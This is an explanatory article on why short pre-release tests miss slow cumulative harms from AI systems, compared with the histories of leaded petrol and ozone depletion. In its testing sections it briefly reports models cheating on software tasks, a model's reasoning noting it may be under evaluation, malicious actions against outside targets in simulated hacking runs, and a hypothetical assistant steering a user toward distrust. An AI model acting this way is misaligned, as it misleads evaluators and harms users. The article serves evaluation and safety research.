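# Detecting slow cumulative harms from AI systems when evaluation windows are short

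## What slow cumulative harm is and what a short test can see

A cumulative harm is damage that builds up from many exposures, each of which looks harmless or negligible on its own. Leaded petrol and the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer are well-documented examples, and both did damage for years before anyone took the measurements that revealed it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems could do damage the same way. The people who test these systems before release usually have a few days or weeks, which is long enough to find many kinds of fault but probably too short to find cumulative harms.

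Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, give the hypothetical example of a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Each reply passes the standard safety evaluations, but the student comes to depend on the companion emotionally and starts to make decisions differently. No single message accounts for the change. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, use another hypothetical case to describe how such a change might happen. A user keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer acknowledges the user's distress and offers a plausible reading of events. Over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and offers more of them, and the user finds it harder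 to consider other explanations.

The student can also serve to explain the terms that researchers use for harms of this type:

- Latency is the time between first exposure and the first observable harm. If the student starts in September and stops seeing friends in February, the latency is five months.
- The baseline is the level of an outcome before exposure began, against which researchers measure change. Here it is how often the student saw friends in August.
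- Dose-response is the relation between how much exposure there is and how large the effect is. Two hours of chat a day might do twice the damage of one hour, or one hour might do none and two a great deal.
- Attribution means showing that a particular exposure, and not something else, caused a change. Perhaps the companion drew the student away from friends, or perhaps a quarrel with the friends drove the student to the companion.
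- The evaluation window is the period over which someone observes a system, or the people using it, before judging it safe. A tester who has the companion for one week in August will observe nothing that happens in February.

### How developers test frontier models before release

A pre-deployment test is any evaluation of an AI system before its release to users. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models do most of this testing themselves, invite a few outside organisations to do more, and summarise the results in a safety document called a system card.

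OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, describes tests done before the model's release on 3 September 2026. OpenAI tested whether the model refuses harmful requests, withstands jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its refusals), ignores malicious instructions hidden in web pages, answers health questions well and respects restrictions during office and coding work. Most of these tests score one response or one task.

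Two of OpenAI's tests come closer to measuring slow harm. In one, a simulated user has a long conversation with the model about mental health, self-harm or emotional reliance, and the conversation changes with the model's replies. OpenAI uses this format because some problems may emerge only over long exchanges. But the score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy, so the student's companion could score 100%. In the other test, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company, left the earlier conversation in each unchanged, and had the new model, Astra, produce only the final turn. A monitor flagged 34 of those turns (0.063%) as serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. From this large sample, OpenAI can learn a good deal about what Astra does next in a situation that other models and people created, but much less about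 where Astra would take a conversation over fifty turns of its own.

Outside evaluators work under tighter limits. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra through simulated hacking challenges and found malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Short tests are good at detecting such actions because each one happens within a single run and is recorded in the transcript. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. Because of this and the short window, Apollo held that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment (whether it pursues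 what its developers intend).

Even quantities that can be measured within a short evaluation window can be hard to estimate. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, mainly examined GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities rather than its behavioral tendencies. It estimated the length, in hours of human work, of software tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating by the model counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

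Three days of access is short but not extreme. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the access times that developers and evaluators had disclosed up to April 2026. The list is a rough guide because an AI model did much of the compiling, which miclchen spot-checked, and many companies disclose no duration. The table below takes five rows from the list and adds Apollo's figure for Astra.

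| Model | Outside evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | US CAISI, AISI's American counterpart | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo Research | 3 days |

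Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that in one to three weeks evaluators can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they have no time to design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, saying that developing the experiments would have taken too long.

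In June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, directed agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The public may get the model later still. An earlier draft had 90 days, according to TechTarget. The framework covers only models that pass a threshold of cyber capability, which the director of the National Security Agency applies using classified benchmarks, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Developers also choose which foreign governments can test their models. Anthropic let AISI test Mythos 5 but kept Mythos 5.1 out of British pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

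A 90-day window would very likely have been better for finding dangerous capabilities, since it allows more tests of the model, but it would have made little difference for cumulative harm. Before release there are hardly any users to observe. Detecting cumulative harm requires post-deployment monitoring, the systematic observation of a system and its effects after release. Windows are short there too, and *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes controlled studies of chatbot users that ran for three to twelve weeks.

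### Four ways a harm can fall outside the window

A short test can miss a harm because the harm grows with use, starts only after a delay, or is too small to detect in a small sample, or because the system's behaviour changes after the test. The distinction matters because a longer test window helps with only some of these problems.

Some harms grow with use. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that one biased answer may have little influence on a person who makes hiring decisions, while repeated exposure to subtle bias can shape how that person decides. If, for illustration, the share of biased decisions rose by half a percentage point a week, the increase would be one point after two weeks, too small to distinguish from ordinary weekly variation, and 26 points after a year. Because the effect is present from the start, a tester who knew the dose-response relation could measure a heavy dose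 over a short time and extrapolate, but testers mostly don't know that relation for AI systems.

When an effect is delayed, early data show no trend to extrapolate. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (2026) describes long conversations between simulated children and AI companions, scored on 24 kinds of developmental risk. For the simulated children who seemed safer, some risks became visible only late in the run, so short evaluations overestimated safety. This is decent evidence that a companion's conduct late in a long relationship can differ from its conduct at the start, but weak evidence about real children. As Li and colleagues remark of such methods in general, simulated distress or dependence does not establish distress or dependence in people.

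An effect can also be too small in each person to detect easily, and running the test for more weeks may not help. An experiment needs about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people differ) at the conventional 5% significance level. With 100 people in each group, the smallest shift it could detect as reliably is about four times as large. Yet a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation could matter a great deal across hundreds of millions of users.

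An effect can also be rare. Anthropic found one class of unwanted action in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored. If something happens with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of one in 10,000, a tester who reads 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of finding nothing, while a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce 10,000 cases in that day. Finding no cases in a large sample doesn't rule out a rare effect either. OpenAI's monitor raised no flag of the highest severity in its 54,218 replayed tasks. When no cases are found, a standard rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at 3/*n*, so even with a perfect monitor the true rate could be as high as one in 18,000.

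The last possibility is that the test was accurate and then went out of date. Sometimes this happens before release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not run tests to verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, so the public had to take OpenAI's word that they worked. Charnock and colleagues note that the longer evaluators have a model before launch, the more the developer may change it in the meantime. A test can also go out of date when a developer releases new products that use the model. Less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools and acting on its own outputs. Its behaviour may also drift, or change gradually during use, without anyone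 altering it. The remedy is to test again, however long the first test was.

### Trajectory neglect

Li and colleagues at Arizona State University use the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on histories of AI use when safety work gives priority to vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. They build on earlier writing about accumulative existential risk, in which many small disruptions gradually weaken a society, but most of their own examples involve ordinary daily use.

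They give three reasons why these harms are hard to see. The first is salience. A reviewer can copy a dangerous answer and show it to colleagues, but a slow loss of confidence in one's own judgement produces no single example to show. The second is attribution. If a user grows more isolated while using an assistant, using it may be a cause of the isolation, a response to it, or both. The third is measurement. An output test has a target behaviour and a repeatable score, but researchers studying users must decide which outcome to measure, for how long, against what baseline, and how much change matters. An average over all users can hide harm to a minority, and a careless search for harmed minorities will produce false positives.

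The thesis combines a logical point with a claim about the field, and the logical point is stronger. Finding nothing unacceptable in sampled outputs does not show that a system is safe for sustained use. This is true even when the sample includes long conversations, if the assessor labels only the final answer. Li and colleagues support their claim that the field neglects trajectories with argument rather than a count. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations accounted for interaction between people and the system. That figure is three years old, and OpenAI's simulated conversations suggest that practice has changed somewhat.

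Li and colleagues do not treat a long interaction as a harm in itself. People also learn through repetition, and users often seek advice because they want to change. Some studies of AI companions report that people feel less lonely for a while after using them. An assessor therefore has to specify an adverse outcome and then examine how it relates to use. A cap on conversation length would miss several of the mechanisms that concern Li and colleagues. They respond to the objection that such research is expensive and could delay useful products by arguing that the evidence should be in proportion to the system's role, with more required for a persistent personal adviser than for a tool that does one isolated task.

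### Testing interactions instead of single outputs

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that current evaluation methods have three faults. They are static, scoring single prompts and replies even though people return over many sessions. They are designed for one universal user, although people differ and models adapt to them. They also lack construct validity, meaning that they measure something other than the harm in question. For example, a tester can establish that a reply contains manipulative language without learning whether it changed anyone's decision.

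The proposed alternative starts from a realistic scenario, defined by what the user wants and how they work with the system. The evaluator then describes how a model's behaviour could affect a person, varies that behaviour, and measures the effect using questionnaires and people's actions, such as whether they follow the advice. Finally, the evaluator chooses how to involve people. Logs of real conversations are authentic, but they are private and make it hard to identify causes. Controlled experiments can identify causes but are expensive and artificial. Simulated users are cheap and spare real people from harm, though they can understate the differences between groups.

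A simulated conversation of thirty turns is interactive but may take only minutes, so the proposal addresses the unit of evaluation more than the length of the window. It does suggest one way a short test could help detect slow harm. Once experiments with people have linked a pattern in a model's behaviour to an effect on users, developers can check new models for that pattern with an ordinary static test. But somebody must first run an experiment long enough for the effect to appear, and there must be reason to think the link still holds for the next model. Ibrahim and colleagues also concede that controlled studies of individuals can miss changes in institutions and professions.

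Weidinger and colleagues use medicine as a model for detecting harms that no pre-release test anticipates. Health providers, patients and manufacturers report side effects to regulators. Such reports helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and the authorities adjusted the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17, the worst-affected group. A similar system might not catch the student's case. Patients with heart inflammation go to a doctor, who can file a report, but a student who has gradually stopped seeing friends may not think there is anything to report.

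## Leaded petrol: why the harm stayed hidden and what revealed it

From February 1923, American filling stations sold petrol containing tetraethyl lead, a compound that stops engines from knocking. The lead left the exhaust as fine dust, which people breathed in and swallowed. Doctors had known since Roman times that lead is poisonous, but the amounts that came from petrol rarely made anyone visibly ill. They lowered children's IQ by a few points, which parents couldn't notice because they didn't know how clever their children would have been without the lead. Doctors therefore had few cases to report, and it took about sixty years and several new kinds of measurement to establish the harm.

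### The poisonings of 1924 and the conference of 1925

The first victims were the men who made the additive. In late October 1924, workers at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent, and five died within days. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, a history of the additive, counts at least 19 deaths at three plants, though other counts are lower. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales. In May 1925 the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, suspended sales everywhere.

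These deaths were easy to connect to their cause because the men fell ill soon after heavy exposure, at the same few workplaces, with obvious symptoms. But the deaths provided little evidence about the risk to motorists and pedestrians, who would take in far smaller amounts for far longer. Hugh Cumming, the Surgeon General (head of the US Public Health Service), called a conference on this wider question for 20 May 1925.

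At the conference, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson estimated how much lead a city dweller would inhale (U.S. Public Health Service, *Proceedings of a Conference*, 1925). He started from carbon monoxide, which he and a colleague had measured in streets and garages. Exhaust from leaded petrol would carry about 1.4 milligrams of lead for each litre of carbon monoxide. If street air contained one part carbon monoxide in 10,000, a man who breathed 4,000 to 5,000 litres of air in ten hours would inhale about half a milligram of lead. One toxicologist had estimated that a milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Henderson admitted that the dose would be lower if some of the lead stuck in the muffler.

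Henderson also predicted that lead poisoning would "come on so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government became aware of it (quoted in Needleman and Gee, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*).

The industry had a real case too. Charles Kettering, the president of Ethyl, told the conference that cars were getting about 5% of the energy out of their petrol. Engineers could improve on this by compressing the fuel and air more before the spark. The mixture then burns more efficiently, less old exhaust stays in the cylinder, and the hot gas touches less metal. But at high compression ordinary petrol burned much too fast and made the engine knock, which worried drivers and could damage the engine. Adding two to four grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon stopped the knock for about a penny. Kovarik writes in *Charles F. Kettering and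 the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* that the result was more power and efficiency, at a time when many people expected American oil to run out within decades.

Ethyl could also point out that it had followed medical advice to stop sending the concentrated fluid to filling stations, and that after 27 months of sales nobody had confirmed a case of poisoning in a motorist. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department argued that this should have been long enough for such cases to appear. Needleman and Gee report that he was also a paid consultant to Ethyl.

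The industry had weaker support for its claim that only lead could prevent engine knock. Kovarik documents that General Motors researchers had studied alcohol and benzene as alternatives, and that petrol with 10–20% alcohol resisted knocking as well as leaded petrol did. Lead was cheaper and more profitable.

### Two years of exposure, examined once

The conference asked a committee of seven medical and scientific experts for an answer by January 1926. The committee had no time to follow people over the coming years, so it looked for men who had already used leaded petrol for as long as possible, and found them in Dayton and Cincinnati, Ohio. The results appear in the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926).

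The study was carefully designed for its day. Doctors examined 252 men in five groups, and only the doctor who took the work history knew which group a man belonged to. The other doctors recorded symptoms, tested muscle strength and took samples. Laboratory staff measured lead in the men's faeces and counted "stippled" red blood cells, whose dark specks are a sign of lead absorption.

| Group | Men | Men with stippled cells |
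|---|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary petrol | 36 | 12% |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 | 12% |
| Garage workers and petrol handlers, ordinary petrol | 21 | More than among drivers |
| Garage workers and petrol handlers, leaded petrol | 57 | More again |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 | Over 90% |

The study included the factory workers to check that its method could detect lead poisoning, and the doctors found clear signs of poisoning in that group. They found no signs that they could attribute to leaded petrol among the drivers and garage workers, although garage workers who handled the fuel seemed to be storing a little more lead than the others. The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that suitable regulations controlled its distribution and use.

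The doctors saw each man once, in October or early November 1925. The committee worked for roughly seven months, which some later histories mistakenly give as the length of the study. The median exposure was about two years, and the committee said its negative result applied only to exposure of that length. It warned that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead in the body could cause poisoning or "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". It wrote that the investigation must not lapse and urged asking Congress for money to continue it.

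Running the study for longer would not have fixed its other gaps. All the subjects were adult men, and children are much more sensitive to lead. The doctors asked the men a few questions about things like memory and sleep but did not otherwise assess their minds. The groups were also so small that a modern intelligence test would have had the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two groups of drivers only if the difference was at least 8 or 9 IQ points or so. Leaded petrol never made up more than 5% of the petrol sold in either city, so even the men who drove on it were breathing mostly unleaded exhaust from other cars. In later decades, nearly all American petrol contained lead.

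The committee had only estimates of the general public's exposure. One member, Reid Hunt of Harvard, tentatively put the lead in street air at 0.02 micrograms per cubic metre, according to Kovarik. He relied on a test at Ethyl's laboratory in which most of the lead seemed to stay inside the engine. Henderson's figures imply more than 100 micrograms. Neither man had measured the lead in street air. In 1977 the air of Philadelphia contained 1.3 to 1.6 micrograms, so Hunt's estimate was far too low as a guide to later levels and Henderson's was probably far too high, although Henderson was describing streets full of traffic.

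### How Robert Kehoe's approach worked

The investigation lapsed when the Public Health Service left further research to the industry. For about forty years, nearly all of that research came from a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati that General Motors, DuPont and Ethyl had paid to set up. Its director, Robert Kehoe, was also Ethyl's medical director. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) describes how Kehoe's way of arguing kept lead in petrol for decades.

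At the 1925 conference, Kehoe promised that if anyone showed an actual danger to the public, Ethyl would stop distributing leaded petrol "from that moment". Until then, he argued, nobody should give up so useful a product "on the basis of opinions". This rule might have worked for a harm that appears quickly, but the promise was not legally binding, and critics could only produce facts that somebody had collected. Once the industry was paying for almost all the research, the people who needed proof of harm depended on those who had most to lose from it. Meanwhile, sales grew. Nriagu also points out that any study contains some uncertainty, so the industry could always ask for another.

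Kehoe then treated lead as a natural part of the human body. He found it in workers who did not handle tetraethyl lead, and reasoned that if everyone had it, it could not be doing much harm. He also had volunteers eat or breathe lead for months, sometimes years, and concluded that the body eventually gets rid of as much as it takes in. This work led to a threshold for poisoning in adults of 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, and anyone below it was supposedly safe.

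This was partly right, since rocks and soil contain lead and people took it in from food and drink as well as from the air. But a stable level of lead in the body can still be harmful, and a threshold based on visible symptoms does not account for effects that a doctor cannot see.

Kehoe's first "unexposed" controls worked in the same Dayton plant as the exposed men, and critics objected that they were breathing the same fumes. So he went to a farming village outside Mexico City, far from industry, and found lead there as well. He took this as proof that lead was normal. But as Needleman (1998) points out in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, the villagers ate from pottery that contained lead, and Kehoe himself had measured it.

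A contaminated control group hides harm in a simple way. Suppose that everyone carries an amount of lead *b* from polluted surroundings, and that workers carry an extra amount *e* from their jobs. Comparing workers with controls measures the harm done by going from *b* to *b* + *e*. It leaves out the harm done by going from almost no lead to *b*, which everybody has suffered. If petrol pollutes the whole country evenly, *e* is zero and the comparison finds nothing, however poisonous the lead is. (Researchers will have the same trouble with AI systems that nearly everyone uses.)

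Lead's harm was especially hard to detect because the first few micrograms do the most damage. Lanphear and colleagues (2005) pooled the records of 1,333 children from seven long-running studies. IQ fell by about four points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, by about two more between 10 and 20, and by about one more between 20 and 30. So a researcher who compared children at 30 with "unexposed" children at 20 would find a deficit of one point, when the deficit relative to children at 2.4 was about seven. Reliably detecting a one-point deficit takes about 3,500 children in each group, compared with about 70 for a seven-point deficit.

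Kehoe also had measurements taken over time, but they misled him. He told a Senate hearing in 1966 that lead in Cincinnati's air had not risen since 1937, despite the growth in traffic, and he attributed an earlier fall to changes in coal burning. According to Needleman, the early measurements had included more industrial sites than the later ones. If lead from traffic rises while sampling moves away from factories, the average can stay flat or fall. Measurements from the National Air Sampling Network indicated that lead was rising.

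### Clair Patterson's clean laboratory and the pre-industrial baseline

The first person to challenge Kehoe effectively was Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology with no background in medicine. Patterson was trying to date the Earth by measuring the lead that forms as uranium decays. His samples kept showing too much lead because it was getting in from the air, the water, the chemicals and even his own hair.

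Patterson built a laboratory that kept lead out. He filtered the air, purified the water and chemicals, and had everyone wear gowns and masks. This let him date the Earth at about 4.5 billion years. He also learned that other laboratories had been unknowingly contaminating their samples with lead, and so could not tell a natural level from a polluted one. The 1926 investigators had a small version of this problem. Unused charcoal from one of their air samplers already contained lead, which they had to subtract from their measurements.

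In *Contaminated and natural lead environments of man* (1965), Patterson distinguished "typical" lead levels, which are whatever most people have now, from the "natural" levels they would have without mining, smelting and leaded petrol. Kehoe had treated the two as the same. From the chemistry of the Earth's crust and oceans, Patterson estimated that typical Americans had at least 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. He put the natural level in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre, against more than 1 microgram in cities, a 2,000-fold increase.

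Physical records then supported the argument. Greenland's ice builds up in layers, so researchers can date a slice and measure the lead that fell with the snow. Murozumi, Chow and Patterson (1969) found less than 0.001 micrograms of lead per kilogram in ice from about 800 BC and more than 0.2 in snow from 1965, with the steepest rise after 1940. Patterson also studied bodies buried before the Iron Age. Later work on ancient bones raised the estimate of how far lead in modern people exceeded the natural level, and Needleman and Gee put it at about 600 times.

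By the 1960s there was probably nobody left who was free of industrial lead, and nobody had properly measured lead levels in the population before 1923. No new study of living people could therefore establish a baseline. But old ice and skeletons preserved evidence of earlier lead levels, which researchers could measure in a clean enough laboratory.

Patterson had shown that lead exposure was far above the natural level, but not that it hurt anyone. His claim that Americans were suffering "severe chronic lead insult" turned out to be broadly right but went well beyond his own measurements. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper before publication, thought it naive and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. At the 1966 hearing, Patterson argued that the illness doctors recognised was one end of a continuum of poisoning, and Kehoe conceded that few people would be as certain as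 he was that lower doses were harmless. According to Needleman, Patterson lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute after a visit from Ethyl, and some of his university's trustees tried to have him dismissed.

### Lead in children's teeth

To find out whether ordinary exposure did harm, researchers had to compare children who had absorbed different amounts of lead but had never been ill from it. Blood tests were a poor guide because they mainly reflect exposure over the past few weeks. A child who took in a lot of lead at the age of two may have an unremarkable blood lead level at seven. Baby teeth store lead as they grow, and children start to shed them at about six, so researchers could use them to measure earlier exposure.

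Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead levels* (Needleman and colleagues, 1979) compared detailed test results from 58 children with high tooth lead and 100 with low tooth lead. The high-lead children scored about 4.5 IQ points lower on average and did worse on tests of attention and language. None of the 39 other factors examined, such as the parents' education, accounted for the difference. Teachers, who did not know the lead results, also rated the behaviour of 2,146 children. The more lead in a child's teeth, the more often the teacher reported problems such as distractibility, so the study found a dose-response relation as well as a difference between extremes.

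A loss of about five IQ points, which industry representatives called small, is large for a population, even though one child's score might vary by that much from one test to another. If average IQ falls from 100 to 95 and the spread stays the same, the share of people below 70 roughly doubles and the share above 130 falls by more than half.

The study had a serious weakness, because poor families tend to live with more lead and many other disadvantages, which statistical adjustment may not fully account for. In 1982 a scientist who worked with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating data, but Kovarik reports that an advisory council of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) eventually dismissed the charge. In 1991 the National Institutes of Health received a complaint, the idea for which Kovarik traces to a law firm representing Ethyl. Kovarik says the inquiry vindicated Needleman's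 methods, which slightly overstates the result. A hearing board at the University of Pittsburgh found no misconduct in 1992, but it criticised the paper's account of how the team had selected children, and Needleman later published a correction.

Other researchers settled the scientific question by finding the same thing in other children, so the conclusion would be the same today even without the 1979 paper. The studies that Lanphear and colleagues pooled followed children from infancy and measured their blood lead before testing their intelligence. This makes it harder to argue that the link exists only because less able children swallow more dust and paint.

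### A national blood survey while the dose was falling

Children got lead from paint, food cans and water pipes as well as from petrol. So even people who accepted that lead harmed children could doubt that taking it out of petrol would help much.

The evidence on that point came from a reduction in petrol lead that began partly to protect catalytic converters. Car makers planned to fit these devices, which clean exhaust using platinum, to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970. Lead ruins the platinum, so cars with converters needed unleaded fuel. In 1973 the EPA also ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol generally, to protect health. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won in 1974, but in 1976 the full appeals court ruled that the EPA could act to prevent harm without first proving that harm had occurred, which was roughly the opposite of Kehoe's rule.

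By luck, a national health survey was examining a representative sample of the US population from 1976 to 1980. Annest, Pirkle and colleagues (1983), in *Chronological trend in blood lead levels between 1976 and 1980*, analysed blood from nearly 10,000 of the people surveyed. Average blood lead fell 37%, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, while the lead used in petrol fell by about half.

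The survey compared the same population at higher and lower doses, so it did not need an unexposed group, even though everybody was contaminated at the start. Because the sample was representative, the survey also avoided the false trend that Kehoe's air measurements may have shown as sampling moved from factory districts to suburbs.

Annest and colleagues also checked for other ways a false trend could have arisen. The survey teams visited different places in different years, so the analysis adjusted for region, season, income and whether people lived in cities, as well as for age, race and sex. Blood lead fell in all the main groups. Control samples showed no drift in the laboratory's measurements large enough to explain the drop, and no known source of lead other than petrol had fallen by enough to explain it either. In Philadelphia, airborne lead also fell, from 1.3–1.6 micrograms per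 cubic metre in 1977 to 0.3–0.4 in 1980.

The case that lead in petrol was raising lead in blood was strong because chemists could follow the lead from the fuel to the air to the blood, and because the changes were roughly the expected size. Without that evidence, the fall in both over four years would have been weak evidence of cause, because many things fall over any four years (a later section covers how long a record must be). The survey connected petrol with blood lead but did not measure intelligence. Needleman's study and its successors connected lead in the body with lower IQ. Regulators needed both connections to know that cutting the lead in petrol would protect children's minds.

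### The phase-out and the total damage

In January 1986, the EPA cut the limit to 0.1 grams of lead per gallon. The amount of lead in American petrol had by that point fallen by more than 98% since 1970. A full ban for road vehicles followed in 1996. By then the average blood lead of young American children was 3.6 micrograms per decilitre, down from about 16 in the mid-1970s. European countries banned most leaded petrol by 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost a century after the first sale.

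As exposure fell, researchers could study children with very little lead in their blood, and they found harm at levels that doctors had recently considered safe. In the 1960s American health authorities regarded a child's blood lead as elevated at 60 micrograms per decilitre, and by the early 1990s they had lowered that threshold to 10. Researchers have still not found a clearly harmless level.

Nriagu cites an estimate that American vehicles burned more than 6 million tons of lead between 1926 and 1985. In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) combined blood surveys with records of leaded petrol use to estimate the childhood blood lead of people born before the surveys began. They then applied the relation between blood lead and IQ from earlier research. They estimated that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive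 in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, or 2.6 points per person, with most of the loss among people born between 1951 and 1980. The total could be off by a good deal because it depends on reconstructed exposures for people who weren't tested as children. It also includes lead from paint and other sources, but petrol was probably the main reason the losses were so much larger for people born in those decades than for people born later.

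## Ozone depletion: a predicted harm that early records could not show

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, between about 10 and 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. When this ozone layer gets thinner, more of that light reaches the ground and people get more skin cancers and cataracts.

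Researchers were much better placed to detect ozone depletion than they had been to detect the harm from leaded petrol. In 1974 two chemists predicted it and explained how it would happen. Stations around the world were already measuring ozone, but the global records showed no clear change for about ten years. The first clear change appeared over Antarctica in spring, where almost nobody was looking for it, and it was far larger than the models had predicted.

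### How chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers put them in spray cans, fridges, air conditioners and foam, partly because they hardly react with anything. Rowland and Molina (1975), in *Chlorofluoromethanes in the environment*, point out that CFCs also barely dissolve in water. Rain therefore doesn't wash them out of the lower atmosphere, and nothing there breaks them down, so they eventually drift up to the stratosphere.

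The same two chemists had worked out what happens next. Molina and Rowland (1974), in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, argued that strong ultraviolet light splits the CFC molecule and frees a chlorine atom, which then destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (ClO). The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom, which produces more ordinary oxygen and releases the chlorine atom to react with ozone again. One chlorine atom can destroy roughly 10,000 ozone molecules before another reaction removes it from the cycle.

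Scientists predicted that CFCs would deplete ozone slowly. *Ozone Trend Detectability* (Campbell, 1981) reports that a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated the world would eventually lose 6 to 7.5% of its ozone if emissions of the two main CFCs continued at their 1973 rate, with an uncertainty range of 2% to at least 20%. Half of the loss would take about 50 years, or 0.07% a year (range 0.02% to 0.20%). Because CFCs last in the air for 50 years or more, the damage would continue long after people stopped making them.

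### Why the global records showed no trend

Most ground stations measured ozone with a Dobson spectrophotometer, which compares ultraviolet light at wavelengths ozone absorbs strongly with light at wavelengths it absorbs weakly. The world average is about 300 Dobson units, equal to a layer of pure ozone three millimetres thick at ground level. Typical values range from 230 to 500 units depending on the place, season and weather, while the predicted loss was about 0.2 units a year.

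In July 1977 NASA brought atmospheric scientists and statisticians to Boulder, Colorado, to discuss how small a change in ozone they could detect and whether depletion had begun. (The proceedings were published in 1981.) They could not agree on the smallest detectable change, with estimates ranging from 1.5% to about 6%. The low figure came from William Hill and two colleagues, who calculated that records from nine stations would reveal an abnormal change of 0.26% a year if it lasted for six years. No data set since 1970 had shown even a 1.5% change, so the participants generally accepted that there was no empirical evidence of a significant change in global ozone. But some argued that the predicted trend was below the detection threshold and so could not be ruled out.

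They were right. At the panel's central estimate, ozone would have fallen by about half a percent between 1970 and 1977, and even at the top of the range it would have fallen by only 1.4%. The records would have looked much the same whether or not CFCs were destroying ozone, so the null result was almost no evidence against the theory. (The next section gives a formula for how long a record has to be.)

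A few more years of data did not help much. One analysis of 36 stations from 1970 to 1983 estimated a change of −0.14% a decade, plus or minus 1.08. Models by then predicted a loss of about 1% a decade, which was still within the margin of error (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018, *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*). The stations were also mostly on land in the northern hemisphere. A National Academies report warned that estimating a trend was much easier than showing what had caused it.

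The global loss did show up later. *Measured Ozone Depletion* reports that ozone fell by about 3% a decade from 1978 to 1991, averaged over the world outside the polar regions and after allowing for known natural variation. The theory had correctly predicted a loss, but the early 1980s predictions of its size were too low.

Much of the discussion in Boulder was about errors. Reid Basher, who studied faults in the Dobson instruments, pointed out that the only errors that seriously endanger a trend estimate are those that can have trends themselves. Random errors average out over the years, but if an optical part slowly deteriorates, the instrument can show a false decline or hide a real one. Kehoe's measurements of lead in air may have gone wrong in a similar way, as his sampling moved away from factories. The statistician John Tukey warned about autocorrelation, the tendency of successive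 measurements to resemble each other. Two series with strong autocorrelation can seem closely related even when they are unrelated, so researchers could easily attribute a change in ozone to the wrong cause.

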